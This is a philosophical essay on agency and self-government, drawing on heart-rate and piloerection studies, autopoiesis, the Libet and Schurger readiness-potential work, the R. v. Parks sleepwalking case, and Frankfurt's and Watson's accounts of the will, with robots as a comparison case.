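People have a little voluntary control over some functions that seem involuntary. In *Neuroanatomical substrates for the volitional regulation of heart rate*, Jones, Minati and colleagues (2015) asked 15 healthy adults in a brain scanner to raise or lower their heart rate in 90-second blocks while keeping their eyes open and their breathing steady. An on-screen thermometer showed each participant's real heart rate during some blocks, moved at random during others, and showed nothing during the rest.

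Heart rate averaged 76 beats a minute when participants tried to raise it and 72 when they tried to lower it. All but one participant changed their heart rate in the intended directions. The feedback made no significant difference. Breathing rate did not change significantly between conditions, but a person can breathe more deeply without breathing faster. The four-beat gap is modest, and because it compares two kinds of effort, it does not show how far either moved heart rate from its resting level.

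Some people can give themselves goosebumps at will, even though the tiny muscles that raise the hairs are smooth muscles, without the kind of nerve supply that lets people flex a biceps. Heathers, Fayn and colleagues (2018), in *The voluntary control of piloerection*, knew of only three published case studies, each of a single person. They recruited 32 more people online, largely through a Facebook group, and gave them questionnaires. Participants had discovered the ability at an average age of about 17, and most said that the sensation began at the back of the head or neck. One decided to have goosebumps and got them with the next breath out. Another tightened a muscle behind the ears, and several thought about the feeling.

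The study relied on self-reports from self-selected participants, with no skin measurements. People's answers also vary considerably with how they understand the question. When Heathers and colleagues asked 682 psychology students whether they could give themselves goosebumps just by thinking it, 120 said yes. Katahira, Kawakami and colleagues (2020), in *Volitional Control of Piloerection*, screened 4,005 people in Japan, and 112 said yes. They then questioned 64 people who claimed the ability, including three recruited through their own university. Only 39% described a direct act of will or a bodily effort. Another 34% recalled things that normally give them goosebumps, and most of the rest gave no clear answer. The researchers estimated that about 1% of people can produce goosebumps by will or bodily effort.

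Katahira and colleagues also posted small cameras to 18 of the people with the stricter ability, who strapped them to their forearms and tried to raise goosebumps on cue. Fifteen returned complete recordings, which confirmed the effect for the group as a whole. The researchers had favoured volunteers who found it easy, and they could not control conditions in people's homes, but the recordings are much better evidence than a questionnaire.

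The two methods that Katahira and colleagues separated correspond to a general distinction between direct and indirect control. Someone has direct control over a change in her body if she can bring it about without doing something else as a means to it, and indirect control if she has to do something else to bring it about. A man who wants a faster pulse can run on the spot, or sit still and imagine sprinting up a hill. Heathers and colleagues mention that the pupils respond in the expected direction when people imagine a change in brightness. Control in these cases is indirect because the change in the heart or the eye results from running or imagining.

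Indirect control is enough for an action to be intentional under some description. On Davidson's view, the man intentionally raises his pulse by imagining the hill, much as another man turns on the light by flipping a switch. This does not make every later heartbeat something he does. If he controlled his pulse directly, changing it would be more like raising an arm. It is hard to say which kind of control the heart-rate participants had, because the cues on their screen were the words "arousal" and "relaxation". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may have led participants to alter their general state and not just their hearts.

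The label "autonomic" does not settle whether a given event is an action. Goosebumps on a forearm are mere behaviour when a cold wind causes them, but may be an action when the person brings them about on purpose. A premise that sorted events by type of mechanism would get some of these human cases wrong, and it would need a special justification for sorting machine events the same way.

### Organisms that make themselves

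Some biologists and philosophers think the baroreflex, treated so far as something that happens in the woman, is part of what makes her autonomous. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the way living things are organised. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains it as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can work. Varela later used "autonomy" for the more general pattern of a closed circle of processes that depend on one another, whether or not they are chemical.

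A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make its own wick or wax. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes organisms from flames and hurricanes, which organise themselves but do not manufacture their own working parts. Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that self-production is not enough for agency, because a system could in principle produce itself and still be unable to respond when conditions got worse. He also requires adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate itself and its interactions with its surroundings so as to stay viable.

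In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into three conditions for minimal agency and tested them on simple cases. The first, individuality, requires a system to distinguish itself from its environment by its own activity, without an observer drawing the boundary. The second, interactional asymmetry, requires it to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. The third, normativity, requires it to regulate this interaction by a norm that arises from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

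| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition needs the most care, because physical influence always runs both ways. Energy is no test, since a gliding bird uses hardly any of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues write the relation as

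dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Q stands for the conditions that shape how each affects the other, and p for some of those conditions. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent changes some of the conditions during an interval T. For example, a diver on a cliff tenses her legs and jumps, exchanging the support of the rock for free fall. Her fall is then physically almost the same as that of someone who slipped, but it began differently. The paper acknowledges that this test is incomplete, because a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another changing quantity.

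The bacterium meets all three conditions because it continually rebuilds itself, changes how its flagella turn, and helps keep itself alive by swimming towards food.

The woman's baroreflex serves her survival, but that may not make it her action. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open. They hold that an agent must regulate its exchanges as a whole, and a reflex works largely independently of the rest of the organism. Tomczyk treats unconscious bodily processes as actions of the organism, whose goal is survival. She assigns activities such as voting or writing a book to the person, a system organised around other goals. If Tomczyk is right, an event can be the organism's action without being the woman's. The autonomy of the woman's body also doesn't show that she governs herself, since a patient in a coma may regulate her blood pressure normally.

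### Why robots fall short

Barandiaran and colleagues denied that the robots of their day were agents, for reasons that had little to do with computation. A robot's parts hold together mechanically, and we count them as one thing because the whole is useful to us. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they hold that people give an artefact its identity, while an organism has its own. They also say that a system that only satisfies external norms, for instance by optimising a function someone else has fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. On their account, an agent's behaviour has to matter to its own continued existence.

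The delivery robot meets none of these criteria. Even if it drives itself to a charger when its battery runs low, its body doesn't depend on charging the way a bacterium's body depends on food. The robot can stand in a cupboard with a flat battery for a month and work again once recharged, but a bacterium whose processes have permanently run down has nothing left to restart them. Replacing a hand-written braking rule with a learned one would change little, as long as developers still chose what the training rewarded and mechanics still supplied the parts.

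This gives anyone who uses "autonomy" to mean self-maintenance a limited reason to deny that present robots have it. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that self-sustaining patterns of behaviour or brain activity might also qualify. Tomczyk argues that a person working closely with a device can form a single system with it that meets the conditions, although that system is not alive. This is weak evidence about machines on their own because, as she says, the living person is what makes the system meet them. She nevertheless suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever made one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

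The first condition also depends on how we define the system's boundary. Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk discusses, points out that if we take the whole cat family as the system, the kitten is warmed from within it, and the family looks like an agent. If the answer depends on where an observer draws the boundary, the first condition is less useful for identifying agents than it seemed. Anyone applying it to a robot would have to say whether the system is the machine alone or includes the mechanics who repair it.

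### The claim that organisms do not compute

Jaeger and colleagues go much further, arguing that agency in organisms is not computational at all and that algorithms, and the machines that run them, can only mimic it. If they are right and intentional action requires this kind of agency, then the strong reading of premise 2 is true and nothing a system does by computing can be an intentional action.

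Jaeger and colleagues start their argument from relevance. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where indefinitely many things might matter and the cues are scarce or misleading. An algorithm works in a small world, whose possible inputs, operations and goals somebody has already specified, at least implicitly. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm can do this in general, because nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the relevant ones in different situations have no property in common. Searching for the relevant features requires deciding where to search, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Organisms do find out what is relevant, so they must do it some other way.

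The other way depends on self-maintenance. Things are relevant to an organism because it has goals, and it has goals because it must keep making itself or die. Its goals, the actions open to it and the opportunities it finds in its surroundings shape one another, so one cannot fix any of them first and calculate the rest. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can imitate parts of this process but deny that any program could capture all of it.

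A defender of computation can object that the same regress would threaten an organism if it had to work out what was relevant before every step. Presumably it does not have to, because evolution has already fixed much of what can affect it. Barandiaran and colleagues note that for a bacterium following a chemical gradient, the surroundings amount to a series of rises and falls in the concentration of one chemical. That looks like a small world, and evolution seems to have done for the bacterium roughly what an engineer does for a robot. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the robot's frame serves the engineer's ends while the bacterium's serves its own. That may be true, but a difference in whose goals are at stake does not show that the bacterium does something no algorithm could do.

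Even if no general formula for relevance exists, a particular animal might still find what is relevant by a computable process. Animals get by with imperfect methods and often miss what matters, so an algorithm would not have to solve the general problem to do equally well in the same surroundings. Mutual dependence does not by itself put a process beyond computation either, since programs routinely solve for quantities that depend on one another. To rule computation out, Jaeger and colleagues need to show that organisms change their own goals and possibilities in a way no program could reproduce, and the fact that organisms make themselves does not obviously show this.

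Suppose engineers built a machine whose parts continually made and repaired one another, and which would fall apart permanently if it stopped searching for materials. It might use a computer to choose where to search. Under the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, the machine could be an agent, as long as the other parts sustained the computer and the computer did not impose a fixed norm on them. It would both maintain itself and compute its outputs.

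## Habits, skills and the unconscious start of action

People do most things in a day without deciding to, though few of these actions are reflexes. They drum their fingers, change gear and lock the door behind them, usually while thinking about something else. The woman who stopped for the man in the doorway hardly had time to decide. If she still stopped on purpose, something other than a conscious decision just beforehand must have connected her intention to the movement.

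An intention may cause a movement directly, as when a guest decides to raise his glass and then raises it. It may also frame many smaller movements. A woman driving home doesn't separately intend each of the hundreds of small movements she makes, but her intention to drive home explains why she makes movements of that kind, and she would stop making them if she gave it up. Other movements seem to involve no intention at all.

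### Fidgeting

A student sitting an exam jiggles her foot. She isn't trying to achieve anything by it, and she may not know she is doing it until someone points it out. Brian O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts, and one of his examples is the idle movement of the tongue in the mouth. He thought that we do these things, although they are not intentional under any description. If he was right, Davidson's condition that an agent's act must be intentional under some description is too strict. Davidson's defenders can reply that the student's foot merely moves, much as her pupils widen when the light fades.

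Helen Steward sides with O'Shaughnessy. Cohen (2015), in *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention*, explains Steward's view in terms of settling. An event is settled at the moment it can no longer fail to happen. Steward thinks that the student settles whether her foot jiggles, even without intending anything, provided that whatever produces the movement is subordinate to her conscious systems. This means that the student could consciously change or prevent the movement. She can stop her foot as soon as she notices it moving, but she cannot do the same with her pupils. Steward uses this view in a larger argument that determinism is false, because nobody could settle anything if it were true, and people and animals do settle things.

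Cohen objects with a story about Jones, who is taking an exam. Black has secretly put a chip in her brain that makes her foot jiggle when he presses a button, unless she intends to keep her foot still. Jones is concentrating on her exam and has formed no such intention, so her foot jiggles when Black presses the button. She could have prevented this, so Steward's condition implies that she settled whether her foot jiggled. Cohen finds this hard to believe, because if anyone settled it, Black did.

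Steward could add that no other person's intentions may be directly involved. But a stray electromagnetic field might have the same effect as the chip, and it would be odd if Jones settled the movement in the case of the field but not in the case of the chip. She could instead specify how a person's mental states must produce the movement. Cohen thinks this would undermine her case against causal theories of action, which rests partly on the claim that no such specification can succeed. He concludes that people settle only what they bring about through a conscious intention.

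Ordinary fidgeting differs from Jones's case because it comes from the student's own restlessness rather than from a device. That makes it more natural to call the fidgeting hers, but it doesn't make it intentional. One could accept Cohen's conclusion about settling and still count fidgeting as a minor kind of action.

### Driving home and returning a serve

A man drives home along his usual route while planning a meeting. He brakes at the lights and turns left at the crossroads without attending to either. In *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, Rigato (2019) counts the left turn as an action because it serves the man's general intention to arrive safely. If a passenger asked him why he turned, he would know the answer.

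Rigato treats absent-mindedness differently. Suppose the man comes in talking, puts his keys down somewhere and later has no idea where or why. She denies that he performed an action, and puts his behaviour in the same class as anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient cannot control one hand and it may unbutton a shirt while the other tries to button it up. The comparison seems too harsh. Rigato herself notes that absent-minded people tend to follow their habits, so someone may put car keys in the wrong pocket but is unlikely to flush them down the toilet. The man could also have stopped if he had noticed what he was doing, whereas the patient notices and still can't stop the hand.

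Some philosophers doubt that we need to mention the driver's mental states at all. Hubert Dreyfus and others, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, emphasise skilled coping, in which people respond fluently to a situation without planning or reasoning, as in driving or jazz improvisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case, a mental representation for every small adjustment would overload the driver's mind with highly specific contents. Philosophers also do not agree on what a mental representation is, and they can explain the driving without mental representations, by the driver's trained dispositions and the direct influence of the road.

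The second of these points is weak, because people can have representations even if there is no agreed theory of them. The first is stronger, but it counts mainly against the idea that the driver has a separate intention for each turn of the wheel. Defenders of the causal theory don't need that idea, because they can say that his intention to drive home activates motor schemata, which are stored patterns of movement that can run without his thinking about them. The patterns need not be part of what he intends, and he need not consciously consider his intention to drive home either.

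These philosophers add that skilled coping usually serves some longer-term aim. If the driver hears that his daughter is in hospital, he turns off his usual route and uses the same skills to drive there. His new plan explains the change of direction, and it is difficult to describe the plan without saying that he has the hospital in mind. The road home looks the same as before, so the road alone cannot explain the change. But habit can defeat the plan, and ten minutes later he may find himself on his own street, having turned left at the crossroads as usual. Although he was still driving on purpose, he did not mean to go home.

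A tennis player returning a fast serve has less time than the driver. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, notes that first serves in men's professional tennis often exceed 125 miles an hour. At that speed, the ball takes about half a second to reach a receiver standing 12 feet behind the baseline of a 78-foot court. According to Carruthers, what the player sees takes almost that long to reach consciousness. A faster visual pathway, the dorsal stream, guides his movements, while a slower one, the ventral stream, produces his conscious experience. He must therefore choose between forehand and backhand, track the ball and swing almost entirely before he consciously sees how it is moving.

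A serve slows down in the air and when it bounces, so the player has more time than this calculation suggests, and scientists disagree about how long conscious perception takes. He still has little time to decide consciously on his stroke. But he does intend to return the serve, and may have planned beforehand to aim cross-court. If the umpire had stopped play a moment earlier, the player would not have swung in earnest at the same ball. His stroke therefore depends on his intention, even if no conscious decision during that half-second caused it.

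### Mistaken explanations

When asked about his stroke afterwards, the player may say that he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it cross-court. Carruthers argues that this is false if the player means, as he almost certainly does, that he consciously saw and decided. People interpret their own behaviour with the same mental faculty they use to interpret other people's, and this faculty readily supplies beliefs, desires and decisions. Carruthers calls the result, the appearance of having acted intentionally, an illusion of intentionality.

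Carruthers finds the same illusion in habits and strong emotion. A man who gets out the grinder and coffee beans in the kitchen each morning will explain that he wanted coffee and had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this was true while the man was forming the habit, but now the kitchen triggers the sequence and he has no such goal in mind, even unconsciously. People notice this when a habit misfires, as when someone goes into the bathroom for nail scissors on a gloomy afternoon, switches on the light and ends up brushing her teeth. A hiker who bolts from a bear may say that he wanted to get to safety, but his appraisal of the danger set off an urge to run before he could form that aim.

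The toothbrushing case is convincing because the woman's aim was to fetch scissors, and nothing she wanted at that moment explains what she did. The coffee case is less clear. If the man remembers that he must fast before a blood test, he will probably put the beans back. Carruthers could reply that a new decision interrupted the routine, which does not show that a desire for coffee was driving it before. Perhaps so, but the routine would still depend on his not objecting to it, which gives him more control over it than he has over a reflex.

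Part of the disagreement is over the word "intentional". Carruthers reserves it for actions that a person selects in light of her beliefs and desires. In one of Davidson's examples, a cook adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, without thinking about it. For this to be intentional, Davidson requires only that the cook would have reasoned from his beliefs and desires to adding the spice if he had been aware of them. On that view, the tennis player can be right that he returned the serve on purpose even if he is wrong that he consciously decided to.

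Psychologists had already cast doubt on people's explanations of what they do. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants gave reasons that could not have been their actual reasons. Critics have found serious problems in the methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer their reasons instead of observing them directly, but accepted that these inferences are often correct. A person's sincere report of why she acted is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence, and a language model's report about its own output needs at least as much checking.

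### A drive while asleep

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. Prosecutors charged him with murder and attempted murder, and he argued in his defence that he had been sleepwalking.

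The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992) records the evidence at Parks's trial. He had gambled, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job, but he got on very well with his wife's parents, who knew of his troubles and supported him. Several members of his family had sleep problems. Five doctors testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution had its own experts in court but did not call them to disagree. The doctors said that a sleepwalker cannot think, form intentions or act voluntarily. One explained that in deep sleep the cortex is effectively in a coma, while older structures deeper in the brain can still move a person about and respond to stimuli.

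The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. A crime normally requires both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to kill. Parks's defence concerned the act. Under Canadian law, a movement counts as the accused's criminal act only if it is voluntary, and the prosecution must prove that it was. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* quotes the Supreme Court's earlier definition of automatism as the state of someone who, "though capable of action, is not conscious of what he is doing".

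The parties in the Supreme Court disputed whether sleepwalking is a disease of the mind. If it were, Parks would have received an insanity verdict instead of a full acquittal. The court upheld the acquittal but said that other evidence might lead to a different result in another case. In the English case *Burgess*, the evidence was that sleepwalking was a pathological condition, and the defendant received an insanity verdict. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the Canadian judges failed to clarify the test, and find the case more striking for its facts than for its contribution to the law.

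The jury had to acquit Parks if it had a reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily, so the verdict does not prove that he was asleep. Nobody recorded his brain activity that night. Violent sleepwalking is rare, and the sleep specialist who testified had dealt with only five or six aggressive cases. But if the doctors were right, Parks steered a car for 23 kilometres, presumably slowing for bends and keeping to the road, without the control that the law requires. Complicated behaviour that responds to the surroundings is therefore not enough for voluntary action, let alone intentional action. For the same reason, the delivery robot's ability to find its way across town does not show that it does so on purpose.

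Parks may still have done something in a weaker sense. John Hyman's theory does not define human action by intention, and he lists talking in one's sleep, ducking a blow and some habits among the things people do. *On Action and Integration* revises his theory so that an action depends on the executive system. If that system was inactive while Parks slept, the drive would presumably be an action on Hyman's theory but not on the revised one. Calling the drive an action does not make Parks responsible for it on either theory.

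### Libet's experiment

According to the doctors, Parks was unconscious throughout. Benjamin Libet thought that consciousness comes too late to start even the simplest voluntary movements of people who are wide awake. In 1983, he and his colleagues asked volunteers to flick a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment in advance. The volunteers watched a spot of light circle a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

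Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that builds up before people move of their own accord. It is too faint to see reliably in a single trial, so the researchers aligned about 40 recordings at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. When volunteers reported no advance planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. They reported feeling the urge to move about 350 milliseconds after that, or about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When they reported some planning, the readiness potential began about a second before they moved.

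Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, and that people do not have the kind of free will they usually think they have. He allowed that they might still consciously veto a movement in the last fraction of a second.

Critics have questioned whether people can time an urge to within a few hundredths of a second by watching a clock. Later experiments have dealt with some of the problems of method, but most philosophers who have written about Libet reject his conclusion even if they accept his measurements. An urge that arises 200 milliseconds before a movement can still help to cause it, even if earlier brain activity caused the urge. The volunteers had also consciously agreed to flick their wrists during the session. The experiment concerned only when they would do so, and it gave them no reason to prefer one moment to another.

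### Random drift

Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential marks the start of preparation. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the early part of the signal may come mostly from random fluctuations in brain activity. They adapted a kind of model that psychologists use for perception. In such models, evidence for an answer builds up until it reaches a threshold, at which point the person decides. Someone who moves whenever she likes has no evidence to add up, so in Schurger's model a weak, steady push towards moving combines with noise. Over a short time step Δt, the activity x changes by

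Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The term I is the steady push from the general demand to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x down faster the higher it rises. The noise is ξ, a new random number at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. If that level is just below the threshold, the push alone never produces a movement, and the person moves when a random fluctuation carries x over the threshold.

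Averaging many recordings aligned at the moment x crosses the threshold produces a slow rise, even if nothing prepared the movement in advance. Aligning them this way selects stretches in which x happened to be climbing. The climb is gradual because fluctuations take time to die away, so activity at one moment resembles activity a moment before. Similarly, someone who averaged a lake's level over the weeks before each of its floods would find a gradual rise, even if every flood followed a chance run of wet days.

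Schurger's team tested the model by interrupting people. Participants pressed a button when they liked, but sometimes had to press as soon as they heard a sound, which they couldn't predict and so couldn't prepare for. If the model is right, people whose activity happens to be near the threshold when the sound comes will respond quickly. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a slow negative drift preceded the fast responses and began well before the sound. This result supports the model but doesn't rule out every form of preparation. A defender of Libet might suspect that some sounds came when people were already preparing to press on their own.

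On this account, the decision comes much later than Libet supposed. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports the proposal that it comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of deciding. The 350-millisecond gap would then not be a delay between an unconscious decision and awareness of it. The readiness potential could still help an observer predict that a movement was likely, just as a high water level in a lake makes a flood more likely.

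Researchers have since refined and challenged the model. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaces its independent random numbers with noise that drifts slowly, as real neural activity does. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip the wait for a visual target when they chose, and compared this with skipping on instruction. Brain recordings from different trials became more alike before both kinds of skip, but more so before the self-chosen ones. This suggests that a consistent process precedes self-chosen action, and the model could reproduce the pattern only if its noise decreased before the action.

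*Probing for intentions* (2025) finds in an experiment that the early readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move. This rules out one reason for treating the signal as an intention, but the signal could still reflect either unconscious preparation or random drift. The paper describes the signal's role in starting action as still contested.

### Intentions and stimulus-response systems

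Even if Schurger's model is right, intentions play a part in Libet's experiment. The volunteers moved because they had agreed to, and the steady push in the model represents the demand to move. Without it, they would presumably have sat still through the same fluctuations. A volunteer's intention explains why she flicked her wrist at all, though chance may explain why she did so at one moment and not two seconds later. In most everyday decisions, people also have reasons for the timing; the woman on the pavement, for example, stopped when she did because of where the man was.

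Daniel Wegner claimed more generally that conscious intentions only preview actions and do not cause them. He relied on cases in which people feel in control of something they are not controlling, or control something without feeling that they do. These cases show that the feeling of control can be mistaken, but they no more show that intentions never cause actions than visual illusions show that people never see what is in front of them.

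The experiments and examples are evidence against the view that a conscious decision starts every intentional action. They are compatible with the view that intentions people formed earlier, or are not thinking about, select and stop the routines that move their bodies. On this second view, a person is somewhat more like a system that turns stimuli into responses, because trained routines produce much of the person's movement.

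People can also act without an outside trigger. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-scanning study, found activity building up in sensory, association and motor areas several seconds before people moved of their own accord. A robot's policy can depend on its stored state and a random draw, so it too might leave the depot at a time that nothing in its surroundings determined, but this alone would not show that it left on purpose.

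A rare condition called utilization behaviour gives a better idea of what a mere stimulus-response system lacks. Rigato describes patients with frontal lobe damage who use whatever objects they see. A patient who is shown a pair of glasses puts them on, and if he is shown a second pair, he puts those on over the first. If he sees a hammer and a nail, he hammers the nail into the nearest wall. His movements are skilled and he knows what he is doing, but he does little unless an object prompts him, and he can't stop himself from using the object even when it makes no sense to use it. Patients who recover are puzzled by what they did.

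A healthy person picks up a hammer or leaves it alone depending on what she is trying to do. A robot that brakes for every object within two metres is more like the patient. One that responds differently to the same object depending on its route and delivery is more like the driver on his way to the hospital, at least in how it behaves. This leaves open whether its stored destination amounts to an intention, but its makers don't have to show that it consciously decides before each movement, since the woman on the pavement probably doesn't either.

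## What self-government requires beyond intentional action

A man addicted to heroin hates his addiction and has tried many times to quit. Tonight he struggles against the craving again and loses. He phones a dealer, crosses town, pays and injects himself. These actions are intentional, since he wants the drug, knows how to get it and controls his movements throughout. But it would be odd to say that he is governing himself.

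"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (Harry Frankfurt, 1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) describes such a person, the unwilling addict. Unlike the woman whom a cyclist throws against a passer-by, he is not moved by anyone else, and the desire that moves his hand is his own. Yet he may sincerely say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will. Theories of self-government try to explain how that could be true.

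A person can plan his actions and still not govern himself. An unwilling addict may work out on Monday how to have enough of the drug for the weekend, and stick to his plan. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, uses such a case to argue that a person can have stable intentions even when his actions aren't fully attributable to him.

Frankfurt stipulates that the addict cannot resist. Many people with addictions do abstain when enough is at stake, and some treatment programmes reduce drug use by paying patients for negative drug tests. But as long as an addict like Frankfurt's is possible, the example shows that acting intentionally is not sufficient for governing oneself.

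### Wanting to want

Frankfurt thought the addict's trouble lies in how his desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's will, as Frankfurt uses the term, is the first-order desire that moves him to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire.

When somebody wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. The unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, since he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. His craving moves him instead, so his will isn't the one he wants, and Frankfurt concludes that it isn't free.

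A second addict, the wanton, has the same craving and may have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks that all animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton can deliberate skilfully about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt denies that a wanton is a person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* criticises this as stipulation, because most of us would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person.

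A third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says that this man's will is not free either, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he takes the drug of his own free will, because he approves of being moved by it. None of this requires much self-examination, since some people want to be kind and are kind without thinking about it.

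Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire. If the addict's desire to abstain doesn't represent his own point of view merely because he has it, why would his desire that it prevail? He might be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevailed. A third-order desire would raise the same question, as would a desire of any higher order.

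Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He argued that someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, so no question about them remains. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go to a higher order. If the commitment is what makes the desire the person's own, then commitment is the basic idea, and a person can commit himself to a course of action without first considering his desires.

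Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. A person who stops after the second check doesn't stop arbitrarily if she has good reason to trust her answer. This reasonably explains why somebody stops reflecting, but it concedes much of Watson's point. The person stops because she judges that she has got it right, and that judgement is not another desire about her desires.

### Valuing

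Watson preferred to distinguish desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without thinking that this would be good in any way. The player doesn't count the pleasure of the blow as something good to be weighed against the injury.

Watson explained the distinction with decision theory. Suppose an agent can choose among several actions, and each action a could lead to various outcomes s. If V(s) is the value of an outcome and P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, then the expected desirability of the action is

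D(a) = Σ P(s | a) V(s)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. On a view that Watson associates with David Hume, reason works out the probabilities and the sum, but the numbers V(s) come from elsewhere. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also determines what has value and how much, and these judgements can themselves move a person to act. A delivery robot that chose its route by this formula, using values that its developers had entered, would do only the work that Hume left to reason.

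A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge what is best to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. On Watson's view, people govern themselves to the extent that the two agree. They conflict in the unwilling addict, who judges it best to abstain but is moved to take the drug. Watson took a person's values to be the ends and principles she would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as those of a good and defensible life.

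He did not count everything that sounds like a value as one. A woman may feel that divorce is wicked because her parents taught her so, and feel guilty at the thought of it, even though she sees no reason to stay married. Her aversion is then as independent of her judgement as the addict's craving.

Watson argues that a person's values represent her in a way that her desires may not, because she can reject any one value only from the standpoint of others. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left. This is a better place to stop the regress than Frankfurt's, but it shows only that she must have some values, not that each of them is more truly hers than everything she merely wants.

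The distinction between valuing and desiring is also hard to maintain. David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, which would make Watson's theory something like Frankfurt's. Watson could insist that valuing is judging something good, but people sometimes do wholeheartedly what they judge to be second best. Someone who stays out dancing when she thinks she should be asleep may identify fully with what she is doing. Watson later conceded that his early account was too rationalistic for such cases. He had already admitted in *Free Agency* that it did not separate weakness of will from compulsion, and we would hardly want to treat the dancer and the addict alike.

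### Looking for the agent

David Velleman drew a more drastic conclusion from Frankfurt's addict. If a person can disown any desire that causes his action, a desire and a belief can cause a movement without the person taking part. Velleman therefore argued in 1992 that the causal theory of action describes at best a defective kind of action. In full human action, he held, something must play the part of the agent, who considers his competing motives and adds his weight to one of them.

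Velleman looked for a motive to play this part. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, it had to be one that could never come up for review, because an agent can refuse to identify with anything he reviews, and because he is always the one doing the reviewing. Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If a man wonders whether to give this desire up, he will look for reasons for and against doing so, and in looking for them he is already moved by it. When the desire reinforces whichever of his other motives seems to have the best reasons behind it, Velleman says that the man himself has thrown his weight behind that motive.

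Alfred Mele replied that a desire can play the part of the agent only metaphorically, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that Velleman had misdescribed the addict, who does take part in what he does, though in a defective way. If he is right about the addict, the causal theory doesn't leave the agent out of intentional action, but it needs an addition to explain self-government.

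*Agency and Alienation* argues that the mistake lies in Velleman's question. It claims that once we accept that actions are movements caused by states of mind, we will look for the agent among those states and never find her, even if we add more states. It argues that we should instead think about the agent's place in the world. This position is more radical than Mele's because it rejects the causal theory altogether.

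Mele's objection seems right about the metaphor, but Velleman could drop it and keep the useful claim that a self-governing agent cares about having reasons for what it does, and that this concern affects which of its motives prevail. The claim doesn't require any one part of a person or robot to be the agent.

### Commitments over time

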